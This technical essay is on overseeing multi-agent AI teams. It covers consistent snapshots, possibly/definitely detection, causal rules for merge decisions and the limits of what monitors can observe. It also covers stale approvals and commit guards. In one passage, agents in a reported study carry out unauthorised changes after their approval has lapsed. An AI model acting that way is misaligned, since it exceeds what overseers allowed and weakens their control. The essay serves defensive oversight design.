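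A consistent snapshot never includes an effect without its cause. *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) gives a test for this that uses vector clocks. For every pair of agents *i* and *j*, agent *i*'s count of its own events must be at least as high as agent *j*'s count of agent *i*'s events. For example, a snapshot is invalid if agent 1 has counted none of its own events but agent 2 has already counted one of agent 1's events.

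A snapshot that includes a cause without its effect is acceptable. If agent 1 answers after a₁ and agent 2 answers before b₁, the agents hold 20, 30 and 30 dollars, and the other 20 are in transit. The snapshot must then include the message that transfers them, or the overseer will think that 20 dollars have disappeared.

Snapshot isolation gives similar protection within one database by preventing read skew. It can't help here because the allowances are in the agents' own state and in messages between them.

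### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes how to take a consistent snapshot without stopping the work. The method assumes that every channel between two processes delivers all messages in the order sent, after any finite delay. The processes use a special message, the marker, which does not affect their ordinary work.

1. Any process can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
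2. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers on its own outgoing channels in the same way.
3. After recording its state, a process keeps a list of the messages that arrive on each remaining incoming channel until a marker arrives there. The list is the recorded content of that channel.
4. Once every process has received a marker on every incoming channel, the processes send in their records, and someone assembles them.

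The marker separates the messages a process sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards. Since channels keep messages in order, a later message can't arrive before the marker and be included in the receiver's recorded state.

The result of a snapshot can still be surprising. Suppose the agents start again with 40, 30 and 30 dollars, and agent 3 does nothing. Agent 1 begins a snapshot by recording its 40 dollars, but its marker takes a long time to reach agent 2.

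| Moment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | In transit to agent 1 | In transit to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 records its state | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 sends 20 dollars | 20 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent 2 sends 10 dollars | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent 1 receives 10 dollars | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Finished snapshot** | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The marker reaches agent 2 ahead of the 20 dollars. Agent 2 records its own balance of 20 dollars and an empty channel from agent 1, then sends a marker back. Agent 1 received 10 dollars between recording its own state and getting this marker, so it records 10 dollars in transit. With agent 3's 30 dollars, the total is the correct 100, but the system was never in the recorded state.

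The system could have been in the recorded state if agent 2 had sent its 10 dollars before agent 1 sent its 20. Chandy and Lamport prove that a system could always have reached the recorded state from its state at the start of the snapshot, and could have gone on from there to its state at the end. Suppose one process performs an event after recording its state, and the very next event is one that another process performs before recording its own. The second event cannot be the receipt of a message sent in the first, because a marker would have arrived before the message and triggered the recording, so we can swap the two events without changing what either process does. Repeated swaps move all the events that came before their process's recording ahead of all those that came after, and in this new order the system passes through the recorded state.

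An overseer can therefore rely on the total, but should not write in an incident report that agent 1 had 40 dollars at the moment agent 2 had 20.

For AI agents, the harness could handle the markers and save the context without involving the model. Two of the assumptions are harder to meet. Agents' messages may pass through queues and retries that change their order, though Mattern has since described snapshot algorithms that don't need ordered channels. A shop or an email service won't forward markers, so the snapshot can cover only the team's own software.

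### Stable properties and passing ones

A snapshot can reveal a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true, even if the system may never have been in the state the snapshot records. Chandy and Lamport's examples include the end of a computation and a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. For an overseer, stable properties include "an agent has published the password" and "the team's total purchases, before refunds, have exceeded 100 dollars".

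A stable property stays true once it becomes true. If it is true in the snapshot, it is still true when the snapshot is complete, because the system could have gone from the recorded state to its state at completion. If it is false in the snapshot, it was false when the snapshot began but may have become true since. When the overseer reads "not yet over the limit", the system may already be over it.

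The overseer also needs to know which messages are in transit between agents. Suppose a status display shows every agent idle, and the overseer closes the project. If a message from the planner assigning another task was still in transit, the work was not finished. A consistent snapshot would have included that message.

Some properties that look stable can later become false. A deadlock ends if somebody breaks it, and an idle team starts work again when a user writes to it. Chandy and Lamport solve this by numbering the phases of the work. An overseer can then check for "the team has finished task 7", which stays true, instead of "the team is idle".

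Snapshots are much less reliable for properties that come and go, such as "two agents are editing the production settings at the same time". Taking an instantaneous snapshot every minute gives an overseer about a one in six chance of catching a ten-second overlap. A snapshot can also show a state that never occurred, and so report an overlap that didn't happen. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global Predicate Detection*, warn of both errors.

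An overseer can make some of these properties stable by having agents log when they occur. "Agent 1 is using administrator rights" may soon stop being true, but "agent 1 has used administrator rights" stays true once it has happened, and agent 1's harness can record it. Logging does not work for the overlap between two editors, because neither agent's harness can detect it alone.

### "Possibly" and "definitely"

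A monitor inside a distributed system cannot see a single order of events, so Marzullo and Neiger's *Detection of Global State Predicates* defines two senses in which the monitor can detect a condition. Cooper and Marzullo use the same two senses. In their method, processes report relevant events, with their vector clocks, to a monitor, which works out every order of events consistent with the reports.

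- **Possibly Φ** holds if the condition Φ was true at some moment in at least one of these orders.
- **Definitely Φ** holds if Φ was true at some moment in every one of them, though not necessarily the same moment.

An overseer would ask a "possibly" question to check for a danger, such as "Could two agents have been editing the production settings at the same time?" They would ask a "definitely" question to check a safeguard, such as "Were all the agents definitely paused at the same moment, so that the backup is complete?"

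The answers depend on the messages between the agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each edit the settings once.

| Messages between the agents | Possibly both at once | Definitely both at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Agent 1 reports that it has finished, and only then does agent 2 start | No | No |
| Each agent, while still editing, receives word that the other has started | Yes | Yes |

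In the last row, each agent's start happened before the other's finish. Both starts therefore come before both finishes in every possible order, and the edits must have overlapped.

Cooper and Marzullo argue that if Φ describes an erroneous state, "possibly Φ" almost certainly means there is a bug, even if the error did not occur this time. An overseer then has good reason to repair the permissions that allowed the overlap, but little reason to blame an agent, since the overlap may never have happened.

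The method can require a lot of computation. With *n* processes and up to *k* events each, the number of global states grows in proportion to *kⁿ*, which is about 100 million for four agents with 100 events each. Agents can reduce this number by reporting only events that might change the condition. *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods* (Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu) applies a known optimisation technique to the search.

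Both verdicts concern the past. To establish that Φ is true now, Cooper and Marzullo's monitor makes a process wait before any step that could make Φ false, and this delay may change how the system behaves.

Physical clocks can remove some of the ambiguity. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* adds a third verdict, that the condition definitely held in one specific global state. Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, study systems such as fleets of drones, whose clocks stay within a known distance ε of true time. Two events on different machines may have been simultaneous if their timestamps differ by at most 2ε. Their algorithm takes a finished recording and returns every moment when the condition could have held. They ran an approximate version with up to 50 agents.

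Timestamps could probably show the order of most events in a team of language-model agents, because an agent's step takes seconds, while the clocks of Facebook's servers differed by milliseconds. The order would remain uncertain mainly for tool calls that take effect at almost the same time. Timestamps would not help an overseer with reports that have not arrived.

### A merge while the failure report is in transit

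*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes Causal Past Logic, a language for rules that an agent checks before it makes a decision. A rule can refer only to events in the causal past of that decision. @A(φ) means that φ is true at the latest event of agent A that the deciding agent can know about, and φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true ever since.

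In Bollig's example, a TestRunner tests a proposed change to a program, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The condition requires that the tests have passed and that the Committer knows of no later failure or new round of testing. The security scan must meet a similar condition, and both results must be for the version now up for merging.

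The required tests pass, and the report reaches the Committer. The TestRunner keeps testing, finds a fault and sends a second report. Before that report arrives, the Committer receives a proposal to merge. The latest TestRunner event it can know about is still the pass, so the condition is true and the Committer merges a faulty change.

Bollig points out that a monitor with a log of all messages in the order they were sent would detect the failure and block the merge. But the Committer can't have such a log in time, because nobody can log a report before receiving it. The Committer has exactly the information it would have if the later tests had found nothing. Any person or program with the same information would have to treat the two cases alike, so the merge was not a misjudgement by the Committer.

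The workflow's designers could have made the Committer ask the TestRunner for its current status and wait for the reply before merging. If the TestRunner replies after finding the fault, the failure enters the Committer's causal past and the rule blocks the merge. The check slows every merge and still misses any fault that the TestRunner finds after replying. Where a bad merge does serious damage and is hard to reverse, omitting the check would be a design error, even though the Committer applied its rule correctly.

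A Committer can avoid other errors using information it already has. Suppose the report of the pass travels through another agent and arrives after the report of the failure. A Committer that trusts the last report to arrive would merge, despite having evidence that it shouldn't. Under Bollig's scheme, every message carries a vector clock, so an older report can't replace a newer one. Bollig proves that the value each agent calculates for a rule always matches the rule's definition, and has checked the proof by computer.

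The merge rule adds little overhead for a team of four agents. In a test, it took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a synthetic test, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32. Writing the rules takes some care. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct rules in all six trials, but in one trial it first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history and found the mistake through its own tests.

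### When situations that need different actions look alike

Heng gives a general condition for such cases, the observation-aliasing theorem. Let *x* be a possible state of the world, Ω(*x*) what the overseer observes in it, and *C*(*x*) the set of actions that are valid in it. The overseer follows a rule π that assigns an action to each observation. A rule that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation *y*,

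⋂ { *C*(*x*) : Ω(*x*) = *y* } ≠ ∅.

In words, all worlds that look the same must have at least one valid action in common.

If π always works, then π(*y*) is valid in every world that produces the observation *y*, so the intersection contains π(*y*). Conversely, if every intersection contains an action, the overseer can choose one for each observation, which gives a rule that always works.

Guessing helps only a little. If *k* worlds look the same to the overseer and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best success rate the overseer can guarantee is 1/*k*. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the overseer's choice is valid in world *i*. The overseer can't adapt the choice to the world, and each action is valid in at most one, so *p*₁ + … + *pₖ* ≤ 1 and at least one *pᵢ* is at most 1/*k*. The overseer can achieve 1/*k* in every world by picking one valid action for each world and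 choosing among them with equal probability.

A new observation improves the overseers' odds of being right, but discussion among them does not, because everything they tell one another derives from what they have already observed. If three possible worlds look the same to the overseers, one yes-or-no fact can raise their guaranteed success rate from 1/3 to at most 1/2, and two such facts can raise it to 1.

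Heng acknowledges that the underlying idea is old, and the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Its practical value lies in the condition that no single action is acceptable in all the worlds the overseer can't tell apart. If waiting ten minutes is acceptable whether or not a failure report is in transit, the Committer can wait, and there is no impossibility. The theorem matters when caution is also wrong in some of those worlds. For example, an overseer might see an agent copying a whole database off a failing disk and be unable to tell whether this is an authorised rescue or a theft. Stopping the copy would lose the data if it is a rescue, and allowing it would give the data away if it is a theft.

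An overseer can also use the condition to check a dashboard. In Heng's example, a team is allowed to run 20 commands, and the software that enforces the limit stores only whether any are left. It can't distinguish ten remaining commands from one, so it can safely approve only requests for a single command. Storing the number left would let it safely approve larger requests.

Finding the smallest set of fields that an overseer needs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but finding an adequate set is easier. Heng's procedure looks for two situations that the present fields can't distinguish but that allow different actions, adds a field that separates them, and repeats. Heng tried it on 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times. An approval program that kept its original fields and rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. With the new rules but the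 original fields, it blocked 2,618 valid ones. The procedure avoided both errors at 28 percent of the cost of showing every field. The simulation involved no language model, so it tested the choice of fields and not how well an AI overseer would use them.

### A study with one hidden event

Heng also tested how a language model performs when the deciding fact is missing. Each of 40 tasks gave gpt-6-sol a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted or reapplied changes to one setting. The model had to name the current version. Heng left the last event visible in one form of the task and removed it in the other, which left three possible versions and a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

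| Condition | Correct with the event visible | Correct with the event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that could not reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that could read the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
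| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the scores from 12 to 17 differs significantly from the 13.3 expected by chance. The model could only guess, because the hidden form gave it the same text whichever event had occurred. But its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so its confidence reflected the missing information. An overseer built on such a model could use low confidence as a signal to look for more information before acting.

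Other models may not give that signal. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each got all 80 right when told the current version. Without that information, Opus got 13 to 21 right and Haiku got 0 to 6, while guessing would have gotten about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version that was current before the hidden event. It assumed that nothing had changed, which was always wrong in these tasks. An overseer who takes the absence of a report as evidence that all is well makes the same assumption.

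### Several monitors and one verdict

Using several overseers protects against the failure of any one of them, but each then has only part of the evidence. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) studies monitors that jointly check whether a service behaves correctly. Each monitor sends requests to the service, receives responses, exchanges notes with the others through shared memory, and repeatedly reports "yes" or "no". Delays have no limit and all monitors but one may crash, so no monitor can safely wait for another. Under the strictest requirement, some monitor must report "no" if the service has misbehaved, and no monitor may report "no" if it has not.

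The main obstacle is learning the real order of events at different monitors. Getting the monitors to agree is easier, because once one of them reports an error, it can set a shared flag that leads the others to report it too.

Suppose monitor 1 writes the value 5 and monitor 2 then reads 5, which is correct behaviour. In a second run, the read comes first, and the service returns 5 before monitor 1 has requested any write. This violates linearizability, which requires the order of operations to agree with real time. If the monitors communicate only before and after both operations, each monitor goes through the same steps in both runs. They must therefore report the same verdicts, which are wrong for one of the runs. The argument has the same form as the observation-aliasing theorem.

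Castañeda and Rodríguez extend this to all properties that depend on the real order of events at different processes. No set of monitors can decide such a property under these conditions, even if the monitors are allowed to answer "maybe" or choose from an unlimited number of verdicts.

Eventual consistency is hard to check for a different reason. Suppose one process increases a shared counter from 0 to 1, but later reads keep returning 0. If they do so forever, the counter violates eventual consistency. But a monitor that reports a violation after a million reads will be wrong if all reads from then on return 1. An overseer therefore can't establish at any particular moment that an eventually consistent ledger has failed to converge, unless the ledger is also required to converge by a deadline.

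Castañeda and Rodríguez first weaken the requirement by allowing a finite number of false alarms. Every monitor must eventually stop reporting errors if the service is correct, and must keep reporting them forever if it is not. Under this requirement, monitors can check a simple eventually consistent counter, but still not linearizability. An overseer also never knows whether another alarm will follow the latest one.

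The other approach builds on their earlier work and slightly changes the service by wrapping it in software. This software records each request in shared memory before passing it on, and attaches to each response a list of the requests recorded so far. The monitors can use these lists to reconstruct a run that resembles the real one. They may report an error even when the real run was correct, but only if they can produce an incorrect run that the service could have generated. Under this requirement, monitors can check linearizability. An alarm then proves that the ledger is unreliable, which an overseer needs to know before trusting it, but not that it gave anyone a wrong answer this time.

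These impossibility results assume that the monitors have no usable clocks. Overseers with synchronised clocks can catch the larger ordering errors, as Lu and colleagues did at Facebook, but will miss some of the smallest.

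## Approvals that become invalid before they are used

An approval can rest on complete and correct information and still be wrong by the time an agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer's agent that may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a claim at 4,800 dollars. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at 7,200 dollars, so the payment now needs a senior reviewer.

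The check-to-use gap is an approval's read-to-action gap, the time between the read it was based on and the approved action. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the same gap between an agent's successive tool calls, where the agent assumes that nothing has changed since it last looked. They examined 66 everyday office, travel and banking tasks that need at least two calls. In 56 of these tasks, a later call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. They are concerned with attackers, but the ordinary work of other agents can change the same data.

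In the earlier calculation, a three-minute review had a 26 percent chance of relying on an outdated reading, but an approval based on an outdated reading can still be correct.

### Mistaken, expired and still valid approvals

An approval is mistaken if the action already broke a rule when the overseer approved it. It has expired if the action was allowed at that time but no longer is. It is still valid if the action remains allowed, even if some of the data behind the approval has changed.

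If a team has spent 90 dollars, but an overseer reads 60 from a lagging replica and then approves a 35-dollar chair, the approval is mistaken even if the overseer's reasoning was sound. A fresher reading would have prevented this mistake, but it can't prevent an approval from expiring, because the change that invalidates the approval happens after the reading.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmless and invalidating changes differ. For example, an agent that may refund up to 100 pounds proposes to refund 80 pounds for a defective product.

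| Change after the proposal | Is the refund still justified? |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes |
| The limit falls from 100 to 90 pounds | Yes |
| The limit falls from 100 to 50 pounds | No |
| A correction shows that the product was not defective | No |
| Another worker issues the refund | No |

Lyu, Ren and colleagues call any change to data the agent has read a version conflict. If the change removes the justification for the pending action, it is also a decision conflict. All five changes are version conflicts, but the new name and the limit of 90 pounds are not decision conflicts. An overseer who ignores version conflicts may pay the customer twice, but if they restart the review after each one, they may never finish it in a busy system.

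### Verdicts that changed within eight steps

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly verdicts go out of date in self-adaptive systems. In such a system, a program called the controller watches a network or service and keeps adjusting it. In the systems they studied, a language model approves each adjustment before it takes effect.

The experimenters recorded runs of five simulated systems. At step *t*, the controller proposed an action based on the latest observation and a short history, and a rule-based checker tested whether the action was admissible in that situation. The experimenters then applied the checker to the same action in the situation recorded *K* steps later. Since the checker always returns the same result for the same input, a different result had to come from the changed situation.

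After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3 percent of cases in the most stable system, which assigns jobs to servers, and in 48.4 percent in the most volatile, a wireless sensor network. These figures include both approvals that had become wrong and refusals that had become unnecessary. An unnecessary refusal means a missed opportunity but does no damage.

To apply such figures to a real system, a reader can convert its delay into steps by dividing the delay by the time between control steps and rounding up. For example, a two-second delay is eight steps in a system that adjusts itself every quarter of a second. The simulators' steps stand for different lengths of time, so the percentages don't show which systems change faster in real time.

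A faster approver would have helped in only some of the systems. In the sensor network and in a system that tunes cloud simulations, the rate was already close to 48 percent after one step. In an online marketplace that repairs its own components, it rose from 16.5 percent after one step to 32.7 percent after eight.

For oversight, the replay is limited because it takes the later situation from the original run, so it doesn't show how the system would have developed if the action had been delayed or refused.

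### The validity horizon

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval its own lifetime, called the validity horizon. It depends on how far the system is from breaking the rule and how fast it has been moving.

Let *z* be the monitored quantity, such as the share of lost data packets, and θ the highest value allowed. The safety margin is *m* = θ − *z*. Recent volatility is a running average of the changes from one step to the next:

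volₜ = 0.1 · |*zₜ* − *zₜ*₋₁| + 0.9 · volₜ₋₁.

The horizon, in steps, is

δ = min(δₘₐₓ, max(*m*, 0) / max(vol, ε)).

The constant ε is a small minimum volatility that prevents an infinite horizon when a quantity briefly stops changing. The cap δₘₐₓ sets the longest horizon allowed. An approved action goes ahead only if the margin is positive and the delay does not exceed δ, rounded down. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback action.

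Suppose the limit for packet loss is 10 percent and the current loss is 6 percent, so the margin is 4 points. Volatility was 0.4 points per step, and the loss has just changed by 1.4 points. The new volatility is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the horizon is 4 / 0.5 = 8 steps. If the loss had been 9 percent with the same volatility, the approval would have lasted two steps.

The following table gives the share of correct approvals that had expired eight steps later.

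| Simulated system | Expired with no time limit | Expired with the validity horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Tuning of cloud simulations | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection under changing load | 6.8% | 0% |
| Assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The approver in this experiment was the rule-based checker, so the figures reflect only expiry, not errors of judgment. Shraga and colleagues tested four language models separately on the sensor network. Between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of the models' approvals were invalid after eight steps, including those that were wrong from the start. The researchers did not test the horizon on language models' approvals.

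A low expiry rate can also come from refusing too much, since a system that refuses everything never acts on an expired approval. In the sensor network, a fixed deadline for all approvals lowered the average performance score from −960 to −1,200. No approvals expired under either a rule that used only the margin or the validity horizon, but the margin rule lowered the score to −1,050, while the horizon left it at −960. This is good evidence that the horizon was selective in that network, but the study did not measure performance in the other four systems.

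The formula would guarantee that an approval stays safe if it used the largest change possible in one step. If *z* can never move by more than *b* per step, an approval is safe for *K* steps whenever *Kb* ≤ *m*. But the formula uses an average of recent changes instead of *b*, and *z* can move by much more than that average in one step. In the example with a horizon of eight steps, a sudden rise of 5 points would invalidate the approval after one step.

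This weakness matters especially for budgets, because spending comes in lumps. Suppose a team spends 2 dollars a minute on average, and an approved purchase would leave 10 dollars in the budget. Dividing the margin by the average gives five minutes before the money runs out. But the team may be making one 30-dollar purchase every 15 minutes, and if the next one comes within a minute, it would break the limit.

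### Three guards at the moment of the write

An expiry time limits how old an approval can be but doesn't account for what has happened since it was given. Agents instructed to check again before they act don't do so reliably. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) told agents that they could make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held, then altered something during the task. In 14 cases, the agents could have discovered the alteration with their read tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the unauthorised change in 8 of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma 4 in 13.

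A commit guard does not rely on the agent being careful, but it is hard to choose what the guard should check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three options on sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role. For each operation, the study includes matching harmful and harmless changes.

- A global-epoch guard refuses the write if anything it tracks in the whole system has changed since the agent's reading.
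- A version guard refuses it if the record that the agent read has changed.
- A condition guard, which the paper calls a predicate guard, ignores versions and checks again whether the action's conditions hold.

An agent is preparing to promote a data snapshot, which would make it the official version of a dataset. Promotion requires the snapshot to have passed validation, and the agent has read version 17 of the snapshot's record.

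| Change before the write | Global-epoch guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, and the record moves to version 18 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An auditor updates a date, and the record moves to version 18 | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

The experimenters ran 3,520 trials of each method on a PostgreSQL database and placed the change exactly between the agent's reading and its write.

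| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global-epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Safe completions include runs in which the guard correctly refused the write and the other writer had already produced the desired result. These runs appear to account for about 20 percentage points of each guard's safe-completion rate. Without them, the agent's own write succeeded safely in about 9 percent of trials with the global-epoch guard, 18 percent with the version guard and 55 percent with the condition guard. The guards rank in the same order, but the relative differences between them look larger.

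The 80 percent reflects how many of the prepared changes touched the agent's record, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary work. In a second test, sixteen other writers worked at random times. As the share of their writes that were harmless rose from 10 to 70 percent, the share of all attempts that the version guard blocked needlessly rose from 4.8 to 45.5 percent. This simpler guard is therefore adequate for records that seldom change, but it can block many attempts needlessly when a record changes often.

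### Why a separate check left the gap open

The separate check read the record, confirmed that the conditions held, and then issued the write as a second command. It did no better than no check because the experimenters always placed the change between the two commands. The condition guard puts the test inside the write, so the database in effect promotes the snapshot only if validation has passed and the snapshot isn't yet promoted. The database tests the record it is changing, and no other writer can alter that record between the test and the update.

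Tests that force the timing exaggerate the danger. When the other writers worked at random times, a separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2 percent of attempts, because a program needs only a fraction of a millisecond between the check and the write. Under the heaviest load in that test, writing without any check was unsafe in up to 66 percent of attempts. A program that checks again just before the action removes most of the risk, and including the check in the write removes the rest. The difference between a separate check and one included in the write matters most for irreversible actions, and for checks by a person or a language model, where the gap lasts seconds or minutes.

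### A version number written by the model

A version guard requires the number of the version the agent read. The software that served the read can record this number, or the model can write it into its proposed action. Zheng and colleagues tried both with the same 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the guard used the model's number, 4.9 percent of all decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the software's record.

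The cause was miscopied version numbers. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If the record doesn't change, the guard compares 18 with the current version, 17, and refuses a harmless action. If validation fails in the meantime, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the guard lets the agent promote a faulty snapshot. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and 14.7 percent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. For models that copied the number faithfully, at most 1.1 percent of decisions did.

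The software already has the right number, so there is no reason to rely on a model to copy it, even a stronger one that would presumably make fewer errors.

### Five hazards outside the declared conditions

A condition guard can check only what its designers wrote down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list of conditions did not mention:

- An approval to grant a role expires.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same dataset.
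- Another program starts to replace the same password or key.
- A new job begins to use a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The quota of workers runs out before the agent adds more.

The condition guard allowed the action in all 20 trials of every hazard. For example, it checked that the approval for the role was marked as approved, which was still true, but had no instruction to check whether the approval had expired.

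The version and global-epoch guards stopped the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the second replacement because each changed the record in question. The guards can therefore catch problems that nobody anticipated, but they also refuse harmless actions. They missed the new job and the exhausted quota because the database stored these in other tables, where the experiment's guards did not track changes.

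The system built by Lyu, Ren and colleagues is a compromise. When a version changes, it rechecks only the conditions that depend on the changed data. If data that may matter has changed and no precise condition covers it, the agent must plan again or stop. The system still needs a full record of what the decision depended on. When the experimenters randomly deleted the link to the one decisive fact in 1, 5 and 10 percent of cases, the system let invalid actions through in 0.95, 5.05 and 9.97 percent.

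The facts an approval depends on may also be in another system. In one demonstration, the refund limit changed in a separate policy record after the last check. A guard that checked only the order's version let the refund through in all 100 runs, because the order had not changed. When the guard also checked the policy's version in the same step, it refused all 100. The runs repeated one scheduled sequence, so they show that the error can occur, but not how often.

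Adding a missing condition may not be enough either. Zheng and colleagues changed the guard for deletions to also require that no job uses the file. This worked if the database had already saved the new job's entry. If another task was still saving it, the entry was not yet visible to the guard, which let the file be deleted in all 100 trials. The error disappeared only when both tasks had to lock the file's record before continuing.

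### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a case in which the result of a freshness check had become outdated. DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, has many servers behind one internet address. A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans listing which servers to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans to the service's addresses. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

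On the night of 19 October 2025, the following happened in the Northern Virginia region.

1. One Enactor made its check and began to apply its plan, but had to retry several addresses and fell far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest plans to all addresses and began to delete plans that were much older.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
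5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted this old plan, which removed every server from the address.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, customers and Amazon's own services could not open new connections to DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the address by 2:25 a.m. Problems in services that depend on DynamoDB lasted into the afternoon. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could correct the fault.

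The delayed Enactor acted on an approval that had expired. It had checked that its plan was new enough when it started, but the plan was far too old by the time it reached the main address. Each update was a transaction, which kept simultaneous updates from mixing two plans. But the transaction did not include the check, so it could not stop an outdated plan from being applied. A version guard on each address that refused any plan older than the one in force would have prevented the overwrite.

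The clean-up selected plans by age, which relied on another undeclared condition, that nothing would still be using a plan that old. If it had checked at the moment of deletion whether an address was still using the plan, the outdated plan would have stayed in place. Customers would then have been sent to an old list of servers, which might have caused trouble, rather than an empty one.

The two programs made these decisions by following simple rules, with no person or language model involved. The check was safe as long as the work after it finished quickly. An overseer who approves an agent's action also assumes that the work will finish quickly, but usually has less reason to.

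### What an approval should contain

A guard can't recheck an approval that is only a "yes", because the approval doesn't specify which changes matter. Suppose the overseer approves the 35-dollar chair when the ledger shows 60 dollars spent. The record of the approval should have at least four parts.

| Part | Example | What it allows the guard to do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Agent 3 orders one chair of a given model from a given shop for 35 dollars | Refuse a different chair, a higher price or a second order |
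| The version seen | Version 212 of the ledger, version 3 of the spending rules | Detect that something has changed |
| The conditions relied on | Total plus 35 dollars is at most 100, and nobody else has ordered a chair | Decide whether the change matters |
| The expiry | One use, before 3 p.m. | Refuse an old approval even if no recorded condition has failed |

If agent 1 then buys pens for 4 dollars, the ledger moves to version 213, but the order can still go ahead because 64 + 35 = 99. If agent 1 buys the 30-dollar licence instead, the guard refuses the chair because 90 + 35 = 125. If the shop raises the chair's price to 38 dollars, the team could still afford it, but the overseer has not approved the purchase at that price. The expiry covers reasons the overseer never wrote down, such as a plan to move to a furnished office next week.

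A single approval must also be both in force and valid for the current version. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still in force. Someone then updates the ticket to version 8. Approval 4 covers version 8, but its owner has withdrawn it. A program that checks the two conditions separately will find that approval 3 is in force and approval 4 matches the current version, and will go ahead even though neither approval meets both conditions.

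*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) also proposes storing the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity, the policy version and the times for later audits. In this design, only the program that checks the approval has the credentials for the action, so an agent can't simply bypass the check. This ensures that the action is the one the reviewer saw, but the outside world can still change after the review. Stored evidence that the balance was 60 dollars helps an auditor, but the guard still needs a condition that it can test against the current balance.

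Santos-Grueiro found that components of LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used agent frameworks, run an approved action without rereading the approval or the outside state. Published fault reports for agent products include five cases, since fixed, in which an approval could still be used after a file, setting or policy it depended on had changed. Newer designs recheck approved actions. *Right to History* (2026) runs all its checks again after approval, because permissions may have changed while the action was waiting, and can treat an unanswered request as refused. *HGC* (2026) ties the approval to one exact revision of the action, rechecks it immediately before sending and allows it to be used only once.

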